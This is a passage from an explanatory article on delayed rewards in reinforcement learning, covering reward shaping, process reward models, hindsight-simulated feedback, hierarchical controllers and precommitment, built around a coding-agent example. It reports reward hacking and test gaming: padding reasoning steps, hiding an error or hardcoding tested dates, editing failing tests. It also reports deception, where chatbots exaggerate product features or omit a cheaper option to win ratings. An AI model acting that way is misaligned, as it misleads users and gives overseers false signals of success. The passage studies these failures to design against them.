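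[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every potential in between. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the final state's potential to 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This amount depends only on where the run began, so the agent's actions can't affect it. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

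In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions still add 3 points for each move forwards, but also subtract 3 for each move back. A step forward and a step back together lose 2 points, as they did before shaping. Likewise, the bicycle agent would have lost on the second half of each lap what it earned on the first.

This proof depends on how a run ends. If a run hits a step limit in a state with a high potential, and the designer doesn't reset that potential to 0, the agent keeps the extra reward. It may then learn to nearly finish the task and stop there.

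Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any added reward not of this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. They trace some well-known shaping failures to such rewards.

A good potential can make a distant goal much easier to learn. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the true value function, since it reduces every shaped value to zero. Even an agent that looked only one step ahead would then choose correctly, because the shaped reward would already account for everything that follows. In practice the potential is an estimate, since a designer who knew the true values would have little need to train the agent. For a grid where moves went astray a fifth of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the potential from the distance to the goal and cut the learning time substantially.

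A poor potential can't change which policy is best, but it can slow the agent's progress towards that policy. Even a good potential may not remove the delay between an action and its reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping adds other rewards but leaves the late one where it is, so the agent still has to carry that reward back to the early actions. In one of their tests, two particular opening moves lost 50 points but led to 150 points at the end of 20 moves, while any other opening earned 50. RUDDER learned to accept the early loss faster than potential-based shaping did with any of three potentials.

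Robotics engineers often use rewards that lack this guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successes in robot learning used simpler, direct rewards for progress. Earlier reports that potential-based shaping speeds up learning came mostly from grid worlds and other small problems. A direct reward can work well if its designer finds and removes each loop like the bicycle's. Such loops can also trap an agent that plans ahead, as can errors in its value function.

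### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Training a language model also requires carrying the score back to earlier steps, since the score usually arrives only at the end. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all current training methods do this with the Monte Carlo approach, which gives every token the same return when there is no discounting. If a coding agent opens ten irrelevant files before it repairs the calendar, training reinforces opening those files along with the repair.

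A process reward model offers finer feedback by scoring each step of the model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe one that Lightman and colleagues trained on a large set of hand-labelled steps. Other researchers avoid the expense of hand-labelling by estimating a step's worth automatically, for instance by having the model finish the answer many times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. These automatic labels are often worse than human ones, and one proposed remedy is to keep only the labels on which two methods agree.

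Yang and colleagues warn that each added reward term gives the model something new to exploit. For example, a model rewarded for steps that look rigorous may learn to insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning. A single reward for a correct answer is harder to exploit, although it can reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

How the step scores are combined also matters. Suppose a process reward model gives three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, where the 0.2 marks a serious error. The total is 2.0. If the language model pads its answer with five trivial steps scoring 0.9 each, the total rises to 6.5, though the error remains. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, identified this kind of summing as a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Cheng's group instead valued each point in an answer by the lowest score still to come, which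 greatly reduced the problem. The padded answer would then still be worth only 0.2. However, one unfairly low score can also give a sound answer a low value.

Adding up step scores creates the same problem as the bicycle agent's reward, because the model gains from each good-looking step and loses nothing for getting no closer to the answer. Ng, Harada and Russell's result suggests another remedy, which is to base rewards only on changes in the estimated chance of success. Padding that left the estimate unchanged would then earn nothing. A step that wrongly raised the estimate would earn a reward, but the model would lose it by the end of the run, provided that the final potential was fixed at 0.

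### Feedback after the consequences

Sometimes the reward comes too early to measure what matters. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation doesn't yet know whether the product will be any good. The rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared this immediate feedback with feedback given after a simulated outcome. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), their method, simulates what the customer does and what results before asking for a judgement. A far-sighted overseer who approves each action can also bring later consequences into an early reward, but this relies on the overseer's prediction of them.

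The main test was an online marketplace with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, a customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and a choice of three products, each with a price and eight features. Some of these details were unspecified even for the chatbot. It could see the rest, but the customer had to ask about the features and sometimes about the price. The customer then bought one of the products or nothing.

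Liang and colleagues measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. If the requirement was 8K resolution and two televisions met it, at $1,438 and $1,860, the first would score 1 and the second about 0.77.

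The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two stores' chatbots had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further examples. They trained the chatbots with PPO, which learns a reward model from the comparisons and generates new answers to maximise its score, and separately with DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly.

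In the main version of RLHS, called partial hindsight, customers learned only about the product they had bought. The results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were as follows:

| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
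| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback and PPO, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Satisfaction had risen throughout training while utility fell. One chatbot told a customer that a television had 8K resolution when its listing didn't specify a resolution. Hindsight raised utility to 0.18, still far from the maximum of 1, but lowered satisfaction from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale.

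Liang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B chatbots, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person worked through one shopping scenario with one chatbot, rated it, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. The first ratings were nearly identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight, so a company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest, hindsight-trained chatbot. After people learned the outcome, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 0.43 for the hindsight chatbot, and their regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchases, were 64% and 23%.

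The pattern also appeared in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. The marketplace training also affected scores on general tests of truthfulness. On one set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

### The limits of simulated hindsight

Partial hindsight can still reward a chatbot for hiding things. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 and didn't mention another at $770 that also qualified. The customer bought the first and could confirm that its racks were adjustable, but the outcome didn't reveal the cheaper one. Another version of the method, oracle hindsight, gives the customer full information, which buyers in real shops rarely get.

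Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can work even with an imperfect simulator, because the simulator predicts outcomes without using what the chatbot told the customer. Exaggeration can't improve the simulated product, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading the customer. The simulator's mistakes still affect training, however. If it wrongly predicted that a brand of television never broke, the chatbot would earn reward for recommending that brand.

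They also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation covers more future steps. With γ at 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 20 steps could leave out as much as 6.8 of a possible 20 points, while stopping after 100 could leave out at most about 0.1. The proof accounts only for missing consequences after the simulation stops and assumes the simulated consequences are correct.

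Being right was easy in the marketplace, because a product's listing either included the required feature or didn't. Real consequences can take months to appear and have many causes, and the customer's preferences may change in the meantime. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. Their human study didn't test real delays either. Participants never owned or used the products, and the median session, including the rating meant to capture long-term satisfaction, took less than five minutes.

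## Adding a controller that can override the immediate choice

Raising the discount factor and improving credit assignment both leave the agent with a single policy that makes a fresh choice at every step. Another approach is to split the agent into a controller, which chooses rarely and looks far ahead, and a lower part, which handles the individual steps. The agent is then only as patient as its controller, which can keep the agent on a course it has begun, set the lower part's rewards, or compete with a habit each time the agent acts.

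### Options

An option is a course of action that can last for several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it by the states in which it can start, the policy that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob and turns it, and it stops once the door is open. A coding agent could have an option for reproducing a crash that starts from a bug report and stops when the program crashes. The stopping rule can include a time limit, in case the crash never occurs on the agent's machine.

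The controller is a policy that chooses among options. In the call-and-return arrangement described in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), the chosen option keeps control until its own stopping rule ends it. The controller can then learn as if the whole option were a single step. If the 20-step calendar repair consists of four options, the controller makes four decisions, so TD learning carries the reward back to the first decision in four runs instead of 20.

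Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms. Agents with options for walking to the doorways reached the goal much faster than agents limited to single moves, even in the first episode. But when the goal was away from the doorways, an agent that had only the doorway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking from one doorway to another.

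Options alone don't make an agent more patient. The learning rule multiplies the value of whatever follows an option by γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the option took, so a reward 20 steps away loses as much value as it would without options. With γ at 0.94, the controller still picks the 1-point workaround over the repair.

Call-and-return also wastes effort when a better course appears partway through. Sutton and colleagues therefore let the controller reconsider at every step. If the agent is in state s and running option o, the controller compares the value of continuing, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again, V(s). It interrupts the option when

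Q(s, o) < V(s)

They prove that an agent using this rule does at least as well from every state as one that never interrupts, and strictly better from any state where an interruption might follow. Under the rule, the agent interrupts only when switching is worth more than continuing, so the first interruption is an improvement, and the same argument applies to each later one. In one test, an agent crossed an open area using options that each led straight to one of seven landmarks. It took 600 steps when it followed every option to the end and 474 when it could interrupt them and cut corners. The best possible route took 425.

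The interruption rule is an override, but it doesn't always favour the later reward, because both values depend on the controller's own γ. Suppose γ is 0.94 and the workaround stays available throughout the repair. Under the rule, the agent would abandon the repair at any of the first three steps, while it was still worth less than 1 point, and this would count as an improvement under the theorem. After three steps the repair is worth 1.05 points and the agent would finish it without help, so holding the agent to its plan for those three steps would be enough to get it through all 20.

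### Managers and workers

A controller can also set the rewards for the lower part of the agent. In Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, a manager sets tasks for a worker and rewards it for completing them. Under a principle called reward hiding, the worker is rewarded for completing a task even if this doesn't help the manager, and gets nothing if it reaches the manager's goal without completing the task. Under information hiding, the manager sees the situation only in coarse terms, and the worker doesn't know the manager's larger task.

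Dayan and Hinton tested a hierarchy of managers in a 32×32 maze, with each lower level in charge of smaller regions. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. It got control back only when the situation changed at its own scale, and it learned from a move only if the levels below had obeyed. This feudal agent was slower than a standard one at first, since many of its moves carried out no order, but later it learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about the comparison because they made little effort to tune the settings.

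Reward hiding was designed to speed up learning, but it is also relevant to self-control, because a worker that never receives the task's reward can't gain by taking a small part of it early.

In the calendar repair, suppose γ is 0.99 for the manager and 0.8 for the worker. The manager values the repair at 2.45 points and the workaround at 1, so it chooses the repair. It sets the first of four subgoals, writing a test that reproduces the crash, and offers the worker half a point for it. Two steps later, the worker opens the failing function and could add a line that hides the error, closing the ticket for 1 point. But that point would go to the manager, and the worker would earn nothing because the test wouldn't exist yet, so it continues with the test. The worker's short horizon does no harm here because it has no faster way to earn a reward than completing the subgoal.

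If the worker also received the task's reward, it would hide the error. At the start, the subgoals completed after 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps and the 3 points for the finished repair would together be worth only about 0.28 points to it, compared with 1 point for the workaround.

In Dayan and Hinton's design, the manager can't override the worker partway through a task. A designer can add that power with Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule. Suppose the test still doesn't crash after five steps, because the test machine has a different version of the date library. The manager estimates that continuing is worth 1.6 points and that reading the user's error log instead is worth 2.1. It interrupts the worker and makes reading the log the new subgoal. The workaround can't trigger the override because it is worth only 1 point, less than either option.

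The outcome now depends on the manager's γ. At 0.94, the manager would prefer the workaround and set hiding the error as the subgoal, which the worker would carry out just as reliably.

Strict reward hiding can lower an agent's score, though. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built a manager and a worker from neural networks. The manager set a direction in which the agent's internal summary of the game should change over roughly the next ten steps. The worker earned the game's own reward plus a weighted bonus for moving in that direction. The agent scored lower in a variant with strict reward hiding, where the worker earned only the bonus. One likely reason is that a worker that receives the game's reward can compensate when the manager sets a poor direction.

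On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps and few rewards, Vezhnevets and colleagues set γ to 0.999 for the manager and 0.99 for the worker, giving effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 steps. Their agent solved the first room within 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. A standard agent needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room, then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million steps. The standard agent's γ was 0.99, so some of the gain may come from the manager's longer horizon rather than from splitting the agent into manager and worker. On two other games, Seaquest and Breakout, a standard agent with γ at 0.95 did best, so a manager with a longer horizon doesn't always help.

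### One language model in both roles

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that lose track of long tasks. For example, an agent that has to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet may head for the cabinet before it has picked up the cup. HiPER uses a single language model as both manager and worker. At every turn, the model writes whether it will keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, and then an action.

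During training, Peng and colleagues estimate a switching gain, which is the value of choosing a new subgoal minus the value of continuing with the old one. Training makes switching more likely when the gain is positive and less likely when it is negative. This is the same comparison as in the interruption rule, but the model learns when to switch instead of computing both values at every step.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method completed 97.4% of household tasks in a text-based simulator and 83.3% of tasks in a simulated web shop. The best earlier method reached 90.8% and 75.2%. The gap was wider on household tasks that required finding and placing two objects (95.5% against 79.2%).

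The model switched subgoals often early in training, then settled into keeping each one for several turns. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that agents that learn their own options tend instead to end up with one option that does the whole task or a controller that switches at every step, and neither divides the work usefully. But nothing in this design hides the task's reward from the part that acts, and Peng and colleagues didn't test the model against a smaller reward placed in its way. Their results show that it organises long tasks better, but not that it resists shortcuts.

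### A planner competing with a habit

In models of human choice, the two parts often compete to control the same action instead of dividing the work. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) describes a habit system that learns from repetition, much as TD learning does, a deliberative system that searches through the likely consequences of each action, and a Pavlovian system that triggers built-in reactions such as approaching food. A model with several systems needs a rule for which one controls the next action, and the paper cites Daw and colleagues (2005) for the idea that the habit system dominates where its estimates are less uncertain.

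Such a rule favours the more certain system, which may not be the more far-sighted one. A coding agent that had shipped hundreds of workarounds would know almost exactly what reward another would earn, but could only roughly predict the reward for a repair in unfamiliar code. The habit would then win just when planning is needed. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that if the habit system also discounts faster and takes over when a reward is close, the agent's preferences reverse.

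In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a different relationship, between a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) describes a planner that can only change what the doer finds rewarding, after which the doer makes the choice. This is close to how a manager in feudal reinforcement learning sets its worker's reward.

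Peysakhovich's own model puts a price on each override. System 1 suggests its favourite action, a*, and System 2 can choose another, a, but pays more the more System 1 loses by it. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards and ψ is the cost of control. In his example, a donut is worth 1 to System 1 and −1 to System 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. The donut scores −1 because it needs no override, and the kale scores 1 − ψ. The agent therefore drinks the kale only if ψ is 2 or less.

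The controller can override the immediate choice at higher values of ψ when the agent chooses in advance. If the agent chooses today what it will have tomorrow, each system discounts the reward by its own γ, and the limit on ψ rises from 2 to 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ at 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, the limit is 3.3. An agent with ψ at 3 would therefore eat a donut now but choose kale for tomorrow.

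Peysakhovich also placed both snacks on a grid and set ψ to 5. An agent that started near the donut ate it, but one that started in the far corner took a detour around it to reach the kale. The detour was wide if System 1 expected to choose every move from the next step onwards, because then every step away from the donut carried a penalty. If System 1 expected to be overruled later, the agent passed one step from the donut. The model computes plans from fixed rewards and doesn't learn, and Peysakhovich tested it only in simulation, so it gives no estimate of the penalty for control in a real person.

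An engineer can choose the value of ψ. At zero, System 2 always wins and incurs no penalty. Muraven's 2017 proposal offers a reason to include a penalty anyway, since a controller that can always suppress its rivals may never stop.

### Self-control that weakens on purpose

Each goal in Muraven's hierarchy has its own feedback loop, which drives the agent to close the gap between its current state and the desired one. For example, a person who needs to feel connected to others may try to make a friend, and to do that may text someone they have just met. In a machine, the designer would specify only the top goals, and the agent would discover the lower ones through exploration.

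Muraven wants an agent to have several top goals that conflict. For example, a coding agent might have to keep the calendar correct, leave the user's other code alone and answer waiting users promptly. To choose among goals, the agent would weigh each one's value, chance of success and delay, and whether it involves a gain or a loss. It would prefer actions that serve several goals. If one route to a goal failed, it would try others, and it would be more reluctant to drop goals higher in the hierarchy.

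Because results often arrive late, the agent would also reward itself for small steps forward. Muraven thinks human emotions provide this reward by tracking how fast a person is progressing. He adds that the feedback should be hard to ignore, alter or replace, and compares tampering with it to drug use.

While the agent pursues one goal, it suppresses its other goals less and less, even if the work is going well, until it turns to something else. Muraven calls this goal fatigue and distinguishes it from hyperbolic discounting because goal fatigue also ends activities that are still pleasant. A very important goal could delay the fatigue.

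Muraven gives no equations, and whether fatigue makes the agent switch goals depends on the missing details. Suppose the agent always pursues the goal that is strongest after suppression. If the repair has strength 3 and answering users has strength 2, the repair would still be stronger even with no suppression, so the agent would never switch. For fatigue to work as Muraven intends, neglected goals would have to gain strength over time, or the agent would have to choose partly at random.

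The human evidence behind goal fatigue has also weakened. Muraven relies on research into ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it once makes the next effort harder. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a replication in which 23 laboratories tested about 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the task hadn't properly strained people's self-control. One of them, Kathleen Vohs, then led a larger project in 36 laboratories, which reported in 2021 that it also found almost no effect. Some researchers still argue that there is a small effect.

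A programmer can make suppression fade whether or not ego depletion is real in people. But if it isn't real, the proposal loses its evidence that this would work well. Muraven argues that evolution and society have tested human self-regulation, fatigue included. Without that fatigue, something else must keep people from obsession, such as having had enough or noticing a better use of their time, and an engineer who copied fatigue would be copying the wrong mechanism.

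Fatigue would also interrupt a 200-step repair as readily as 200 steps spent perfecting a lookup table. As suppression fades, the agent responds more to whatever is nearby, which could be the workaround. Muraven expects competing goals to correct a badly specified one in the long run, but switching only limits how long the agent spends on a bad goal before leaving it and later returning. If all of the agent's goals are measured by passing tests, they share the same flaw. The time limit on an option is a simpler safeguard against endless pursuit. When it expires, the controller chooses again, and it can choose the same option if it is still the best.

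### How the designs compare

| Design | Who sets the subgoals | What a person can inspect | What an override costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Usually the designer | The option in use and its stopping rule | A comparison of two values at each step, which is only as good as the estimates |
| Feudal manager and worker | The manager, from a fixed list of orders | The current order at each level | Early moves wasted while the worker learns to obey |
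| Neural manager and worker | The manager, which learns them | A list of numbers that needs interpreting | A lower score if the worker sees only the manager's reward |
| Language model with written subgoals | The model itself | The subgoal and each decision to keep or switch it, in words | Extra text at every turn and a second value estimate during training |
| Planner and habit | Nobody, since both choose actions directly | Each system's value for each action | ψ times what System 1 gives up |
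| Muraven's goal hierarchy | The designer at the top, the agent below | The active goal and progress on each goal | Suppression that weakens the longer it lasts |

Written subgoals are the easiest to check, and a program can do some of the checking. *HIPIF* (2026) describes a language-model agent that loses reward when its subgoal mentions an object missing from its surroundings, or when it repeats the same action with the same result under one subgoal. These rules catch confusion and lack of progress, but a shortcut such as "store the expected answer for every tested date" would pass both, because the tests exist and the agent can work through them without repeating itself.

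## Removing the tempting option in advance

Precommitment removes the tempting option, or attaches a penalty to it, while the agent still prefers the later reward. A controller, by contrast, has to override the workaround just when it looks best. Many gambling machines in Australia, Canada and Norway use precommitment (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012). Players must set a spending limit before they start, and the machine switches off when they reach it.

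### A choice about a later choice

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, describe precommitment with three states. The agent starts in state P and chooses between two others, which it reaches after the same delay. In state C, both a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one are on offer. In state N, only the larger, later one is. For the calendar program, the diagram looks like this:

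P → C → workaround (1 point now) or repair (3 points, 20 steps later)

P → N → repair only (3 points, 20 steps later)

Suppose the hyperbolic agent from earlier, with k at 0.5, is at P, 20 steps before C or N. At C it would take the workaround for 1 point, since the repair is worth only 0.27 there. If it foresees this at P, it values C at 0.091 points, the discounted value of the workaround, and N at 0.143, the discounted value of the repair. It would therefore sacrifice up to about 0.05 points immediately to go to N.

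With less notice, the agent values the lock less. Eight steps ahead, it values C and N equally, and four steps ahead it would refuse the lock even if it carried no penalty. Rachlin and Green's pigeons showed the same pattern.

### Why a single value per state isn't enough

The calculation above measures both delays directly from P. An agent that learns by TD instead works out the value of each choice at P from the values of the states that follow, which makes precommitment surprisingly hard. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four TD models that reproduce hyperbolic discounting for a single reward:

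- The average-reward model subtracts a fixed amount for each step of delay and sets that amount from the agent's average reward.
- The HDTD (hyperbolically discounted temporal difference) model is a variant that shrinks the value hyperbolically from one step to the next.
- The semi-Markov model treats a whole wait as one long state and applies the hyperbolic formula to it.
- The μAgents model is their own group of micro-agents, each with a different γ.

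Only the μAgents model precommitted. The other three models keep one value for each state. On arrival, N is worth as much as the repair, while C is worth something between the workaround and the repair, because the agent sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. An agent that prefers the workaround therefore values C above N. The delay between P and these states reduces both values, but if it never reverses their order, the agent still prefers C at P.

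A group of micro-agents can reverse the order because it stores several values for each state. Two members are enough to show how, if they act on the average of their values:

| | Workaround, at C | Repair, at C | Workaround, 10 steps earlier | Repair, 10 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient member (γ = 0.95) | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Impatient member (γ = 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
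| Average | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The pair takes the workaround at C, but ten steps earlier it prefers to lock in the repair. At that point, the delay eliminates the impatient member's half of the workaround's value.

In the main simulation, 1,000 micro-agents chose between 10 points after one step and 50 points after 50 steps. They preferred the small reward by 5.2 to 1. Yet 100 steps earlier, they preferred a path that led only to the large reward over one that offered both, by 2.3 to 1.

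Zarr and colleagues, who include the creators of the HDTD model, argue that it can precommit with a minor change: scaling its discounting by the reward still to come in a trial instead of the trial's total reward. This probably works because the remaining reward can differ between the two branches, so the same delay shrinks C and N by different amounts. But they did not publish the simulations behind this claim, and their experiment on people favoured the kind of discounting that the μAgents model uses.

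### Which agents choose a lock

Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that whether impulsive agents precommit more or less than patient ones depends on how much notice they get. Steeper discounters precommitted less with 5 steps' notice but more with 100. Steep discounting makes the small reward more tempting at C, so the agent needs more notice before it prefers the lock. In the calendar example, it needs more than 5 steps at k = 0.2 and more than 9.5 at k = 2. Far enough in advance, the two delays look almost equal to the agent, so it favours the larger reward. A patient agent gains less from a lock because it would often wait anyway.

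These predictions follow from hyperbolic discounting in general, but another is specific to the μAgents model. Tiny differences in the discount curve can decide whether an agent precommits. Cutting the group from 1,000 micro-agents to 100 barely changed the curve but removed the preference for the lock. Raising the highest γ in the smaller group from 0.99 to 0.999 restored it, because the most patient micro-agents contribute most of the value placed on very distant rewards. An engineer who caps γ to keep learning stable, as Fedus and colleagues did, might therefore remove the part of the agent that would lead it to choose a lock.

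People who remove a tempting option in advance aren't necessarily guarding against weak self-control. Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, offered 59 men a choice between a less attractive picture for free and a more attractive one that they had to earn. One task required squeezing a handgrip two, four or six times, and the other required waiting 4, 7 or 10 seconds. In half of the trials, the men could first remove the free option, and they did so about 50% of the time. Being able to remove it raised the share of trials in which they obtained the more attractive picture from 79% to 83% in the squeezing task and from 71% to 77% in the waiting task.

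Without a lock, the men almost never gave up once they had chosen the better picture (0.5% of trials in the squeezing task and 1.7% in the waiting task). They also used the lock more when they already much preferred the better picture to the free one. Studer and colleagues conclude that people removed the free option to strengthen their motivation, not because they expected their willpower to fail. Waiting a few seconds is a mild test of willpower, so the result may not carry over to stronger temptations. If it does, people who choose to use a lock will tend to be those who need it least.

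### Agents that foresee their own bias

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies a simpler kind of impatience. Its agent multiplies any cost or reward in the present step by a bias b, which is greater than 1, and counts later ones at face value. A naive agent plans as if it won't have this bias in later steps, while a sophisticated agent knows that it will.

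Suppose b is 2, so immediate effort feels twice as large, and the agent must write a report that takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, starting at once feels like 2 units, so the naive agent plans to write the report on Friday for 1.5. On Friday, starting feels like 3, so it waits again and spends 2.25 on Saturday. The sophisticated agent foresees the second delay, so on Thursday it compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report immediately. But foresight doesn't remove the bias. If Friday were the deadline, the sophisticated agent would wait until then, just like the naive agent.

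Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent with bias b incurs at most b times the lowest possible cost, however long the task. At each step, the true cost of the option it chooses is no more than the apparent cost of the best first move. That apparent cost is b times the cost of the move itself plus the agent's later costs, which by the same argument are at most b times the minimum for the rest of the task. A naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the number of states, as can the cost of an agent that knows it is biased but underestimates how much. An agent that overestimates its bias as b′ incurs at most b′ times the minimum cost.

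When a task offers rewards rather than penalties, foresight can do great harm. Suppose a coding agent with b at 2 can ship a patch now for 1 point or keep improving it, with the reward rising to 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 and finally 13.0 points. At the fourth opportunity, shipping for 6.9 would feel like 13.7, which is more than the 13.0 available by waiting, so the agent would ship. A sophisticated agent foresees this at the third opportunity, compares an apparent 7.2 now with 6.9 later, and would ship then instead. The same reasoning applies at each earlier opportunity, so it ships at the start for 1 point. A naive agent expects to hold out for 13.0 but ships at the fourth opportunity and earns 6.9. A naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small fraction of it.

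### Which commitment devices help

Since a sophisticated agent can predict where it will give in, it can also see which lock would help. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse three devices:

| Device | In the patch example | Guarantee for any task with n states |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now to increase a later reward | Raising the last reward from 13.0 to 14 makes the agent hold out for it | None that prevents exponentially bad results |
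| Add a bypass that skips intermediate choices | A direct route to the last opportunity earns 13.0 | At least 1/(bn) of the best reward |
| Delete options | Removing the fourth chance to ship earns 13.0 | At least 1/nᵐ of the best reward after deleting at most a share 2/m of the moves, for any m above 2 |

It matters which option the designer removes. Removing the first chance to ship would only move the agent to the second and raise its reward from 1 point to 1.9. The general guarantee for deletion is also weak. With 100 states and m at 4, it lets the designer delete up to half of the moves but ensures only a hundred-millionth of the best reward. On large enough tasks, this is still better than an exponentially small fraction. The proof removes moves around the best route and keeps the route itself, so the designer must know that route to apply the proof directly.

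Offering a larger reward for finishing a task can stop an agent from starting it. In another example with b at 2, the first stage costs 3, after which the agent can finish immediately at a cost of 3 or put off the last stage and finish later at a cost of 5. If the reward is 9, the agent knows that putting off the last stage would lead it to give up, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10 when the time came. It therefore expects to finish immediately, and the whole task feels like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, which is just low enough for it to start. If the reward is 10, the agent knows it would put off the last stage, so the whole task feels like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and it never starts. A deadline that removed the option to delay would solve the problem.

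Kleinberg and colleagues also compare deleting options with placing rewards along the way. Deleting options never requires a larger total reward than intermediate rewards do to get the agent to its goal, and in some tasks the intermediate rewards must add up to almost twice as much.

### When circumstances change

A precommitted agent chooses its plan at the start and follows it throughout. Lesmana and Pun contrast this with a sophisticated agent that can't or won't bind itself. Their subgame-perfect learning, which finds a plan that no future self has a reason to abandon, is a middle course between ignoring future changes of preference and preventing the agent from acting on them. In the calendar example, the three approaches work out as follows:

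| Agent, 20 steps ahead | Its plan | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Repair | Takes the workaround when it becomes available | 1 |
| Sophisticated, with no lock available | Workaround, because it foresees its choice | Takes the workaround | 1 |
| Precommitted | Repair, with the workaround removed | Repairs the bug | 3 |

Precommitment works best here because nothing changes after the agent commits. Lesmana and Pun warn that a plan made at the start can become bad when events don't go as expected, especially over a long run. They prefer a plan that can be revised for an agent that learns while acting on a person's behalf. Precommitted plans can also be hard to compute with standard algorithms.

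Suppose the repair might prove impossible, for instance because the bug is in a library the agent can't change, and the locked agent would then earn nothing. The agent should still accept the lock if the chance of this is below about 36%, since the repair would be worth more than 0.091 points on average. A designer who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 67%, because a one-third chance of earning 3 points is worth 1 point on average. If the risk is between about 36% and 67%, the designer would therefore want the lock and the agent would not, even though they agree about the rewards.

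A penalty is more flexible than a complete ban. The website stickK, for example, charges users' credit cards if they miss a goal they have set. At C, an immediate penalty of 0.73 points would be just enough to make the agent prefer the repair. If the user had a meeting on 29 February and the workaround became worth 2 points, the agent could accept the penalty and ship the workaround. A ban would need an exception for such cases, and a person would have to approve the exception if the agent could otherwise make up an emergency.

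### Locks on a coding agent

Developers can restrict a coding agent in a similar way before it starts. If they make the test files read-only, the agent can't delete a failing test or change its expected answer. If they only tell it to leave the tests alone, it can still edit them, and some agents do. But read-only tests don't stop the agent from adding the line that recognises 29 February 2024, because that line goes into the program.

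A spending limit caps how much money or computing time the agent can use. This contains the damage if the agent works for a long time in the wrong direction. But a tight limit, like a short episode, can leave too few steps for the repair and so favour the workaround, the opposite effect to locking the workaround.

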